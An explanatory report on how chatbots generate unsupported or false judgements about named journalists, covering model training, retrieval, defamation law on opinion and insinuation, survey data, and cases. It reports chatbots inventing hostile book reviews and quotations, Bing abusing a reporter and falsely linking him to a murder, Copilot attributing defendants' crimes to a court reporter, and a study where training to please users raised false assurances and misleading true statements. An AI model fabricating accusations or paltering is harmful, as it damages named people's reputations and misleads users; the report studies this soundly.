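# Unsupported chatbot judgements about named journalists: how they arise, the harm to reputation and to trust in reporting, and the remedies

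## How chatbots come to describe journalists

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary prose. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known; others include Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. A reader who comes across an unfamiliar byline can ask one of them who the reporter is.

When a user asks a chatbot about a journalist who covers the courts for a regional newspaper, the answer may correctly give only her employer and beat. It may state that little reliable information is available, or mix up her details with those of a namesake in another city. Or it may add a judgement, such as that her reporting "has faced questions about accuracy", with no article, ruling or correction to support it.

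An unsupported chatbot judgement about a named journalist can damage her reputation, and if it is false it may be defamatory. Critics of chatbots also worry that readers who see such judgements will stop believing sound reporting. Assessing either claim requires some understanding of how chatbots produce these judgements.

### From question to answer

Underneath the chatbot is a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for each word that could come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are often pieces of words.) After "She covers the", a model might give "courts" 30%, "city" 12% and "war" 2%. The software draws one word according to those odds, adds it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer w₁,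 w₂, …, wₙ to a question q is therefore a product:

P(w₁ … wₙ | q) = P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A chatbot usually picks each word partly by chance, so two people who ask the same question can get different descriptions of the same reporter. Each word also affects which words are likely to follow. After "her work has drawn", the most likely next words are "praise" and "criticism", and the chatbot will probably use one of them even if nobody has praised or criticised her.

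The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text that includes books, websites, forums and news articles. At each point the model assigns a probability p to the word that came next, and the training program calculates a penalty of −log p. The penalty is 0.69 for a word the model rated at one chance in two, and 4.6 for a word it rated at one in a hundred. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words. The penalty depends on how well the model predicted the text, regardless of whether the text was true.

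After pretraining alone, a model continues documents rather than answering questions. Given "Who is this reporter?", it might produce more questions, as if continuing a quiz. Developers therefore train it further to give the kind of answer they want. They start with examples of questions and good replies. Then they generate pairs of answers to the same question, and people, or other models following written guidelines, mark the better one.

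A common method fits a scoring model to those choices. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the formula sets the chance that a judge prefers A at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a lead of one point corresponds to about 73%. Developers then adjust the chatbot's weights towards answers that score well. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from this later training, including its politeness and any readiness to decline a question about a private person. The method is weak for little-known reporters because a judge who has never heard of a reporter can tell whether an answer about her reads well more easily than whether it is right.

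A chatbot's answer also depends on the system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places before the conversation. The operator is the company that runs the product, and it may or may not have built the model. Users ordinarily do not see the system prompt. It can set the chatbot's name and tone, require a web search for questions about living people, or forbid opinions about them.

The model predicts each word from all the text before it, so these instructions affect the probability of every word in the answer. Two products that run the same model can therefore describe the same reporter differently. The user's messages also affect the answer. The question "Who is this reporter, and why does nobody trust her?" assumes that she is distrusted, which makes an answer that agrees more likely.

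### Memory and fetched pages

Many chatbots can also search the web when asked a question and write their answers from the pages they find, which is called retrieval. The model first produces a search query, such as the reporter's name and her newspaper. A search engine returns a list of results, and software copies passages from some of them into the text ahead of the answer. The model still predicts the answer word by word, but the copied passages now strongly affect how likely each word is. Products usually attach links to the pages.

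A chatbot that answers without that step relies on memory, the usual word for whatever its weights preserve from training. The weights don't hold copies of most training articles, though a chatbot can reproduce a passage word for word if it recurs often enough. Chatbots tend to get facts about a head of state right because millions of documents repeat them. A court reporter's career may be covered in only a handful of pages, so errors are more likely. Training data also stops at a cutoff date, so a chatbot may still place a reporter who changed jobs last spring at her old paper.

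When a chatbot takes a damaging sentence from a page it has fetched, anyone can open that page to check it, and the reporter can ask the publisher for a correction. There is no page to open if the sentence came from the model's memory. Asking the chatbot for its source is not a reliable check, because without a search the model predicts the citation word by word, just as it did the sentence, and the article it names may not exist.

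Chatbots can hallucinate, producing fluent output that is false or has no basis in its sources, whether they answer from memory or from retrieved pages. Hallucinations from memory are often invented details, because training has tended to reward guessing over leaving a question unanswered. With retrieval, a chatbot may claim more than the page supports. For example, it may state that an article was wrong when the page records only that a company objected to it. This kind of error is in one way harder to catch, because the link beside it looks like support.

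A chatbot can mix these routes in a single paragraph, taking one sentence from a fetched profile and the next from memory, and a link at the end does not show where the fetched material stops. Search is not always on, either. Semrush, a company that sells search-marketing tools, put the share of ChatGPT sessions with search enabled at between 15% and 66.3% over the period it studied, MediaPost reported. Readers therefore cannot assume that a given description of a reporter came from the web, or that it did not.

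Links also help only the readers who follow them. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, reports that about 4% of all respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the underlying news source, against 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. Most of that gap reflects how few people use chatbots for news, about 9% in those markets. The 4% is somewhat under half of those users, though people's accounts of their own clicking are not very reliable. Those who do click are more likely than search or social media users to want to verify the news or find out more about its source.

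### Why journalists are an unusual subject

Language models sometimes describe all sorts of people badly, but reporters have particular disadvantages, and the first is the byline. A court reporter's name appears above hundreds of stories about fraud, assault and murder trials. Few accountants or engineers have names that appear so often alongside crimes. On a printed page, the layout and the word "By" make it obvious that she reported on the crimes. In the running text used for training, her name is a string of characters that often appears near words about crime, and next-word prediction relies heavily on which words appear near each other.

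Reporters also routinely draw criticism from the people they write about. A company may dispute an investigation, or a minister may call a story a smear, in a statement that names the reporter. Other outlets repeat the minister's statement because a minister made it. Some of this criticism is fair and some is not, but all of it leaves text on the web in which the reporter's name appears beside words like "biased" or "false". Her newspaper may never publish anything comparable in her defence, since an editor who stands by a story often does so in one line.

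For most reporters, a model has a great deal of text carrying their name but very little that describes them. A reporter with twenty years in the job may have written several thousand articles, while others have written only a three-sentence staff biography of her and perhaps a prize announcement. Search engines have the same shortage, so a query about her will mainly return her own stories about other people. Politicians and film stars, by contrast, have profiles, interviews and encyclopaedia entries that state who they are and what they have done.

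Errors about journalists are harmful because a journalist's work depends on being believed. Readers cannot re-interview a reporter's sources, or even learn the names of confidential ones, so they rely on her reputation and her paper's. An unsupported remark that she invents quotations threatens the trust that makes her useful to readers and employable by editors.

### How many people ask

About half of American adults now use chatbots, and about four in ten use them to search for information, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). A smaller share, 13%, said they got news from chatbots. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults for the report in February.

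In a later Pew survey, from the last week of August, 15% of American adults said they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year before (Haner, 2026). Another 20% said they do so rarely, and 65% never. Only 1% prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news. Of those who ever get news from chatbots, 57% said they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

The Reuters Institute's annual *Digital News Report* found that 10% of people worldwide use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, while 1% call AI their main source. The online survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Growth was strongest in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe.

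Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, concluded from the same report that use of chatbots for news was not rising in Britain or the United States. This seems to conflict with the increase Pew found in the United States, but the two surveys asked different questions. The institute counted weekly use, and a person who gets news from a chatbot "sometimes" may do so less than once a week. Pew also held its interviews in August, two months after the institute published its report. The safer reading is that occasional use has grown in the United States and that regular use there is still small.

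Using chatbots for news is more common among young people, heavy news consumers and people at the political extremes. The share is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. It is 18% among the heaviest news consumers, compared with 7% among people who get news once a day, and reaches 16% on the far left and 15% on the far right. These readers are plausibly the most likely to recognise a byline and to have a view about it.

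Search engines now place machine-written summaries above their results, so chatbot users are only some of the people exposed to generated text. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults in the August survey said they see these summaries at least sometimes, and that the share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year. Gottfried and colleagues had found in February that six in ten read them. The Reuters Institute noted that the British version of Google withholds summaries from searches squarely about the latest news but shows them for more contextual ones. A search for a reporter's name looks more like the contextual kind, so someone who has never chosen to use a chatbot may still read a generated description of the reporter.

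There is much less data on how often people use chatbots to look someone up. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT, and Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that about one in five consumer messages to it now seek information. Writing accounts for about the same share. In an earlier OpenAI study, the information category included searches about people, products and current events, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI*, which gives no separate share for people.

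Election use gives some indication of how people ask chatbots about named public figures. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that only 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information on the 2026 midterms, and that most of those had asked about candidates or issues.

Cloaked's *Your Digital First Impression*, the one survey that asked directly whether people look others up with AI tools, polled 1,057 American adults. Cloaked helps people remove personal data from the internet, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Among users of dating apps, 22% had researched someone with an AI tool before a first date, compared with 6% of everyone else. Among active job seekers, 18% had done so before a professional meeting, compared with 9% of others. Nearly half of respondents (47%) did not know they could look themselves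 up with such tools, so many people who are falsely described have probably never seen the description.

None of these surveys counted questions about named journalists. The nearest measure is the Reuters Institute's finding that 33% of people who use chatbots for news, or very roughly 3% of everyone surveyed, ask them how reliable a news source is. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is poor, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. The source is presumably most often an outlet, but for readers who follow a particular journalist, it may be that person.

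## Facts, opinions and insinuations: what counts as an unsupported claim

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a journalist who covers the courts is reliable might read that her work "has been criticized for weak sourcing". That could mean her newspaper printed a correction, or one angry defendant complained online. There could also have been no criticism at all, if the model produced the phrase only because such phrases often follow journalists' names. A reader has to work out what the sentence claims before checking whether anything supports it.

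An evaluative claim judges a person or their work. A claim is unsupported if the chatbot neither has nor shows adequate evidence for it, even if the claim is true. Criticism of a journalist commonly takes one of five forms, which need different evidence.

| Kind of statement | Example | Evidence that would support it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accusation | "She made up a quotation in a trial report." | The report and the court transcript, or her paper's correction | Anyone who can get the transcript |
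| Opinion with its facts stated | "Three of her reports quote only the prosecution, so her coverage is one-sided." | The three reports | Any reader, who may still disagree with the conclusion |
| Opinion that implies undisclosed facts | "She is dishonest." | The particular acts behind the judgement | Nobody, until someone states them |
| Insinuation | "She has faced questions over sourcing." | For the words, an actual question from someone; for the suggestion, faults in her sourcing | Any reader for the words; mainly her editors for the suggestion |
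| Report of unnamed critics | "Her work has been criticized for bias." | Named critics, with what they wrote and where | Nobody, until the critics have names |

### Opinions and the facts behind them

A factual accusation concerns something that either happened or did not. A transcript, for example, will usually show whether a witness said the words a journalist quoted. But most readers have no way to check some factual accusations. If a chatbot wrote that the journalist had made up a confidential source, only the journalist, the source and perhaps an editor could show otherwise.

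Opinions are harder to assess, because the same words can imply a lot or very little depending on the facts given with them. American lawyers explain this with an example from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs. In the version on the legal site LexBlog, a man writes that he has seen his new neighbour only twice in six months, in a deck chair at about half past five with a drink in his hand, and concludes that the neighbour must be an alcoholic. Any reader can see how weak the evidence is. Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *Implied Undisclosed Facts as Basis for Defamation Claim* considers a letter that gives the same conclusion without those observations. The person who receives that letter may well assume that the writer knows something worse.

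The Restatement calls an opinion "pure" if it comes with its facts and "mixed" if it implies facts it does not give, as a Massachusetts court explained in *Pritsker v. Brudnoy* (1983). An implied fact is a factual assertion that a reader would reasonably take the opinion to rest on.

The leading American ruling on implied facts is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990). A school wrestling coach had sued over a newspaper column that suggested he had lied under oath about a brawl at a match. The Court reasoned that anyone who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies knowing facts which show that Jones told an untruth. A speaker who states those facts may still imply something false if they are wrong or incomplete. The Court contrasted this with the remark that a mayor "shows his abysmal ignorance by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin". A listener knows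 what the speaker objects to and can make up their own mind.

A chatbot's bare judgement probably implies more than a stranger's would. Readers who know that chatbots draw on millions of articles may take "she is dishonest" as a summary of those articles, whereas the same words on a forum might look like one person's grudge.

### Insinuation and unnamed critics

Insinuation is wording that leads the reader to a damaging conclusion without stating it. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp, in *Just saying, just kidding*, separates the harmless message in the words from the riskier one the audience infers. In one of her examples, from a 1926 newspaper report, bank robbers asked a cashier whether it wouldn't be a pity if anything happened to his nice little family. If a chatbot writes that a journalist "has faced questions over sourcing", the harmless message is that someone asked questions, and the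 riskier one is that her sources are unreliable.

Camp's account also explains why insinuations are hard to answer. If the reporter replies "that's not true", she denies only that anyone asked about her sources, and someone may well have. If she defends her sources, she states the accusation herself and confirms that it was a natural reading.

Most of the speakers in Camp's examples mislead knowingly, but a chatbot's answer can mislead in the same way without anyone intending it to. Camp's test for responsibility still applies because it depends on how a reasonable audience would interpret the words, whatever the speaker claims to have meant. English libel judges likewise treat the author's intention as irrelevant when they decide what a passage means, according to *When Does an Investigation Become Defamatory?*, an article by the law firm Nelsons on a 2026 case.

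Those judges also grade how strong an accusation is. In *TJM v Chief Constable* (2022) the court listed three points on a continuum: that the person did it, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect it, and that there are grounds to investigate. Taken literally, "has faced questions" barely reaches the weakest of these, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean there are reasonable grounds for suspicion.

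According to a summary in New Law Journal, a publisher trying to prove reasonable grounds for suspicion in an English court generally has to point to the person's own conduct and cannot rely on other people's suspicions or beliefs. This is a sensible standard for chatbots too. If a minister complains about a story, a chatbot can report the complaint, but it needs evidence from the sourcing itself to say that the sourcing was weak. It could also say truthfully that the reporter "has faced questions", but that is true of nearly every reporter who covers disputes.

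Reports of unnamed critics have a similar weakness. The phrase "has been criticized" does not identify the critics, so a reader has nobody to look up. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) classes phrases such as "many experts say" and "widely considered" as weasel words. In answers to prompts about political opinions, rates of weasel words ranged from 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, both released in 2024.

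Those percentages are rough. The category also includes hedges such as "may" and "some", which can be honest. Another language model did the labelling. It matched the majority view of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but the raters hardly agreed with one another. The prompts were about political questions rather than reporters.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors warn, in a guide to recognising machine-written text quoted by the blog defaanged, that chatbots often present the views of one or two sources as widely held. Newer chatbots that search the web may also attribute an opinion to a named reviewer who wrote nothing close to it. Naming a reviewer therefore makes a claim checkable, but does not support it until someone has checked the review.

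### Two early cases

In February 2024, Peter Hasson, an editor at Fox News Digital, asked Google's Gemini what his 2020 book *The Manipulators* was about. The book accuses Google and other technology companies of political bias. *Google Gemini invented fake reviews smearing my book* (Hasson, 2024) reports that the answer included the unsupported statement that the book had drawn criticism for "lacking concrete evidence". When Hasson asked who had made the criticism, Gemini quoted from four negative reviews that did not exist and credited them to real journalists writing in the Washington Free Beacon, Wired, the New York Times and its Book Review.

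Gemini's report was too vague to check, but when Hasson asked a follow-up question, it made four factual claims that anyone could check with a search engine. The Free Beacon had reviewed the book, but a different journalist wrote the review and called the book "excellent". When Hasson asked for links, Gemini answered that it did not have enough information about "that person", and it gave the same reply to two more attempts. Google apologised and told Hasson that Gemini "may not always be accurate or reliable".

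Someone may have made the original complaint, since the book's subject is divisive. Gemini's sentence was still unsupported, because Gemini had made up the only evidence it offered. The answer also wronged the four supposed reviewers by misattributing words to them, and anyone who believed it would have thought they had attacked a colleague's book. The exchange looks suspicious because the book's main target was Google, which built the chatbot, but nothing in the exchange shows that anyone at the company influenced the answer.

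In February 2023, Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, was trying out a preview version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. After he asked whether Microsoft should shut it down over its inaccurate answers, it insulted his looks and character and compared him to Hitler, according to Allyn's report for the American broadcaster NPR, *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired*. It also falsely claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s.

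In *Defamatory Opinions and the Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the law professor George Christie (1977) classed plain insults such as "he is a fool" as opinions. Some such insults suggest that the speaker knows particular facts, while the most abusive may have no connection with any facts. Most of what Bing wrote about O'Brien was abuse with no facts behind it. If a speaker calls a man "evil" without saying what he did, no record could confirm or refute the claim.

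The murder claim was a factual accusation that could be checked against police and court records. Bing also falsely claimed to have evidence for it. The surrounding abuse probably made the accusation easier to dismiss. The same falsehood would have been more believable in a calm biographical paragraph, between O'Brien's employer and his beat.

Microsoft responded by capping the number of consecutive questions, and Bing began to decline some conversations. An executive described the bad exchanges as a handful among many thousands. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, told NPR at the time that Microsoft had released the chatbot irresponsibly. *Chatbots* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Narayanan was arguing that chatbots are becoming more reliable as companies add tools that search the web and retrieve documents.

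### Support, truth and tone

However, chatbots still invent things about journalists, and the inventions are not always unkind. The journalist Peter Charley described a friendly example in an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). Just before his book *The Truth Illusion* came out, he asked Gemini to find early reviews. Gemini summarised the book well, then quoted him from media interviews that never took place. When he asked for details, it falsely cited two Australian radio programmes, an Al Jazeera programme and a publisher's webinar. The invented quotations were close to Charley's real views.

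These claims were false and unsupported, but not hostile. Anyone who checked the broadcasters' archives would quickly have found that they were false, though a reader who liked the quotations would have had little reason to check. Even friendly inventions can cause trouble. If another writer had printed one of the quotations, Charley would have had to disown words that sounded just like him.

A negative claim can be well supported. A chatbot does nothing wrong when it reports a press regulator's ruling against a journalist and links to the ruling, even though the ruling is unflattering. A supported claim can also be false, for instance if a normally careful newspaper wrongly announces a reporter's resignation and a chatbot repeats the news with a link.

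An experiment by Liang and colleagues shows the difference between having no evidence for a claim and having evidence against it. They used a small language model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, as a shopping assistant. In some trials, its private notes showed that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted. In others, the notes did not cover the feature, so a confident yes was unsupported but might have been true. The model gave that answer in 20.9% of these trials at first, and in 84.5% after the researchers trained it to satisfy users immediately. When the notes showed that the feature was missing, false assurances rose from 11.8% to 67.9% after the same training.

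A small model trained to please shoppers is a poor guide to how often today's commercial chatbots make unsupported claims. But the trials without information resemble a question about a little-known reporter. In those trials, the model sometimes claimed that the product had the feature and sometimes that it lacked it. It claimed the feature was missing in 16.8% of them before the training and 5.8% after it.

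An unsupported claim can even be true and damaging at once. Suppose that a chatbot with nothing to go on writes that a certain reporter once made up a quotation, and an inquiry later finds that she did. The accusation was true, but the chatbot would have been just as likely to produce it if she had done nothing. The effect on a careful reader's suspicion follows from a standard rule of probability:

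odds after reading = odds before reading × P(sentence | true) / P(sentence | false)

The two probabilities in the fraction are the chances that the chatbot would make the accusation if it were true and if it were false. For a pure guess they are equal, so the fraction is 1 and the reader should be as suspicious as before. If two reporters in a hundred had made up a quotation and the chatbot accused all hundred, it would falsely accuse 98 of them, and readers would learn nothing about which two were guilty.

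It is often hard to tell from a chatbot's answer whether a claim is knowledge or a guess. A model whose training data includes a dozen accounts of a real scandal may repeat the story correctly without a link, and the result looks the same as an invented story. Readers can weigh only the evidence they can see, so it is safest to believe neither until they find a source.

### True facts that mislead

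An answer can mislead even when every sentence in it is true and every link works. Suppose a reporter has published 3,000 articles, and her newspaper has corrected four of them. When a user asks about her accuracy, the chatbot lists only the four corrections. If the newspaper corrects one article in every 200, a typical colleague with the same output would have had 15 corrections. Her record is unusually good, but most readers of that answer would conclude that she is careless.

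Liang and colleagues call this paltering, meaning literally true statements that mislead. Their definition requires an intention to mislead, but a chatbot could produce the list of corrections without one if a web search for her name and "accuracy" found only the corrections. In their shopping experiment, paltering did more harm than unverified claims after the training to please users, lowering the value of people's choices by an estimated 0.89 on the study's scale, compared with 0.53.

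*Libel by Implication* (2026), from The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, recalls the ship's mate who wrote "Captain sober today" in the log, though the captain never drank. It also describes a 1978 Tennessee case in which a Memphis newspaper's account of a shooting led many readers to believe, wrongly, that the attacker had caught her husband in a compromising position with a Mrs Nichols. The newspaper had left out that Mr Nichols and two neighbours were also there, and that they were all apparently sitting in the living room, talking. The court held that the literal truth of each sentence was no defence if the story as a whole conveyed something false.

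In 2007, Iowa's highest court accepted defamation claims based on what true statements imply, even when public figures bring them, according to *True statements can be defamatory by implication* (2007) from RCFP, an American press-freedom group. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that such rulings are rare because every statement leaves something out and anyone can argue that the full story would sound different.

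The same caution should apply to chatbots. An answer about a reporter can omit her university or her prizes without becoming unsupported. A workable test is whether the missing fact would overturn the conclusion most readers draw. The total of 3,000 articles would overturn it, so the list of corrections is an insinuation, even though each item is well supported. To check the insinuation, a reader would need her newspaper's overall correction rate, which few newspapers publish.

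### Whether it is all just opinion

Chatbots' criticism of journalists can be partly defended on the grounds that journalists are public figures, that criticism of public figures is opinion, and that opinion does no harm. Under the Restatement rule in *Pritsker v. Brudnoy*, a pure opinion is not grounds for a lawsuit "no matter how unjustified and unreasonable" it is. Exaggeration is often harmless too. The U.S. Supreme Court recalled an earlier case in which a newspaper reported that people had called a property developer's bargaining "blackmail". Even a careless reader would have understood that nobody was alleging the crime. A chatbot that calls a columnist's work dull, and shows the columns, treats the columnist no worse than a book reviewer would.

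But much of what chatbots have written about journalists consists of factual claims. Bing's murder claim and Gemini's four reviews were false statements of fact, and adding "in my opinion" would not have changed that. The Court made the same point when it said that calling its imaginary Jones a liar as a matter of opinion "can cause as much damage to reputation" as calling him one outright.

Some lawyers think the Court went too far. *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Twenty-Five Years Later* argues that lower courts have essentially ignored the ruling, including its view that an accusation of lying is a statement of fact. It argues that they were right to, because lying is more complicated than the Court allowed. If so, "she is a liar" may be closer to opinion than the ruling suggests. The argument would not cover a book review that a chatbot had invented, because whether a review exists is a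 simple question of fact.

The objection also depends on every journalist being a public figure, which is doubtful for a court reporter at a regional paper. Whether opinions are harmless is partly an empirical question, and psychologists have run experiments on how innuendo affects its targets.

The usual reason for tolerating harsh opinions, that other people can answer them, applies poorly to chatbots. In *Milkovich* the Court quoted an earlier judge's view that the protected opinions were the sort that "could be corrected by discussion". A columnist's attack on a reporter is published under the columnist's name, so the reporter can reply and readers can compare the two. A chatbot gives its judgement in a private conversation and may word it differently for the next person, so the reporter usually doesn't know there is anything to answer.

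## How a model invents accusations from memory

The four hostile reviews of Peter Hasson's book did not exist, so Gemini cannot have copied them from a web page. To produce such a false accusation, a chatbot must give a damaging answer to a question it should have declined. Hallucination researchers can explain fairly well why models answer when they should decline. They are much less certain why some of the answers are damaging, and the best-known evidence comes from people who looked themselves up.

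### Why guessing pays

Students who don't know an answer often guess, because a blank answer scores nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models hallucinate for much the same reason. Most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a test asks which year a court reporter joined her newspaper, and the model's best candidate has a 20% chance of being right. On average, a guess scores

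0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

while abstention, meaning a reply that the model does not know, scores 0. Over a hundred such questions, a model that always guesses earns about 20 points and makes about 80 false statements. A model that always abstains makes no false statements and earns no points, so it ranks lower. Any chance above zero gives the same result, which means that abstention never wins under this scheme.

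Abstaining can score better than guessing when a test penalizes wrong answers. If the test deducts k points for each wrong answer, the same guess, with its 20% chance of being right, scores 0.2 − 0.8k on average. That average falls to zero, the score for abstaining, when k is 0.25, so abstaining is better under any larger penalty. If k is 1, the guess scores −0.6 on average.

According to a general rule from Kalai and colleagues, a test should deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error if the model should answer only when it is more than t confident. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. So if a false accusation against a reporter does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, the model should be at least 90% sure before it makes one. The usual tests deduct nothing for a wrong date or a wrong accusation. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match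 penalties to real harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its marking guide may still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Developers compete on these tests, so they plausibly favour training methods that happen to encourage guessing. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much of a particular chatbot's guessing comes from that pressure.

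### Facts that appear only once

A model has to guess only when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would leave such gaps even if every document in the training data were true. They compare writing statements with sorting them into valid ones and errors. Writing only valid statements is at least as hard as sorting them, and under the paper's assumptions, a model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting.

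A model can easily sort correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling follows patterns, but it has no pattern to use for birthdays. A reporter's name and beat don't indicate the day she was born, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

The paper derives that, for arbitrary facts like these, a model's error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the entries in a birdwatcher's notebook are species seen only once, the next bird has about a one-in-five chance of being a new species.

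Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears in so many documents, but a regional reporter's university or previous job may appear only in a staff biography.

The limit applies to a model that has only been through pretraining and whose probabilities match how often things are true. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer, so Kalai and colleagues reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

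"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a May 2025 test in which ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama were asked, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, and all three had the title and the year wrong. In another test, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Users can check a chatbot by repeating a question, because one that changes its answer each time is probably guessing. A model can also repeat the same wrong guess, so a consistent answer isn't necessarily correct.

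Although everyone has a birthday, most reporters have never made up a quotation. If a test asked whether a certain reporter had done so, the guess with the best expected score would be "no". The guessing argument therefore explains many wrong dates and job titles, but it doesn't by itself explain invented scandals. Something else has to make damaging words likely, such as the text around the reporter's name or the wording of the question.

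### Names that look familiar

Developers train models to decline questions about people they have no information on. Researchers who have studied what happens inside models report that declining seems to depend partly on whether the name is familiar to the model.

A model represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks each list into a few recurring patterns, known as features, many of which correspond to something a person can name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this tool to small models from Google and Meta. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

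Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and the same features worked across all four categories. "LeBron James" activated a known-name feature, and both the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name feature.

The team then changed the strength of these features while a model answered 100 questions about unknown names, to test whether the features affected its answers. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B, the model declined almost every question. When they removed that feature's influence, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown. The larger models showed similar but weaker effects.

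Certain components of the model normally carry facts about a name to the point where the model writes its answer. Part of the explanation is that the unknown-name feature makes these components draw less on the name.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declined to answer by default because a circuit that led to "I don't have enough information" was active for any question. A feature for well-known names switched that circuit off, so Claude answered a question about Michael Jordan but declined one about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When Anthropic's researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude quite consistently answered, falsely, that Batkin plays chess.

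The mechanism can also fail on its own. If Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the known-name features may still switch off the default refusal, and Claude then makes up a plausible answer. For example, it credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write. When the researchers suppressed the known-name features, Claude eventually declined to answer.

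A byline could plausibly cause the same misfire, since it makes a reporter's name familiar without adding much information about her. But neither team tested journalists. Ferrando and colleagues discarded every name for which the model got some facts right but too few to count as known. Those names are the most like a regional reporter's, so the results describe known and unknown names better than those in between. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

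Familiarity is only one influence on whether a model declines. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with between 3 and 14 billion weights. Just before a model produced its first word, they calculated

Δ = score of the likeliest answering word − score of the likeliest abstaining word

A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. On one unanswerable question, Δ was 3.25 for Qwen 3.5 4B. The scores are logarithmic, so the best answering word was about e^3.25, or 26, times as likely as the best abstaining word.

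A model processes text through a stack of layers. Nguyen and colleagues found that components in the earlier layers promote an answer, while components in later layers suppress it when the question looks unanswerable, but often too weakly. Making the answering components ten times stronger almost eliminated mistaken refusals, but strengthening the abstaining components even a thousandfold left unsupported answers largely unchanged.

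This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that the model refuses by default and familiarity cancels the refusal. Both findings could be right, because the teams studied different models and different kinds of question. Anthropic's example was an unknown name, whereas many of Nguyen and colleagues' questions were unanswerable for other reasons, such as a missing document. In both accounts, the model contains some signal that it lacks the answer but answers anyway.

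### A court reporter and other people's crimes

In 2024 the German journalist Martin Bernklau typed his name and home town into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it handled his articles. Copilot falsely described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a fraudster who preyed on the bereaved, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). Bernklau had covered trials in Tübingen for decades, and Copilot had attributed to him the crimes and histories of defendants he had written about.

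Bernklau asked whether he was a convicted father. Copilot falsely confirmed that he was and expressed regret that such a man had a family, according to a transcript of a German television report published by the video company alugha. Copilot also gave his real address, phone number and directions to his home. These correct details made the answer more dangerous, and probably more convincing to anyone who knew where he lived.

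Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, said in Nieman Lab that the error came from word association, because years of bylines had linked Bernklau's name to words about abuse, violence and fraud.

A simple measure of association shows how this could happen. Suppose that the word "defendant" appears in 1% of newspaper articles, but in 90% of those that carry a certain reporter's name. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the strength of the link, which statisticians call lift:

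lift = P("defendant" | name) / P("defendant") = 0.90 / 0.01 = 90

A burglar whose name appears only in court reports could get the same score, because lift measures how much more often the name and the word occur together than chance would predict and contains no information about who was on trial.

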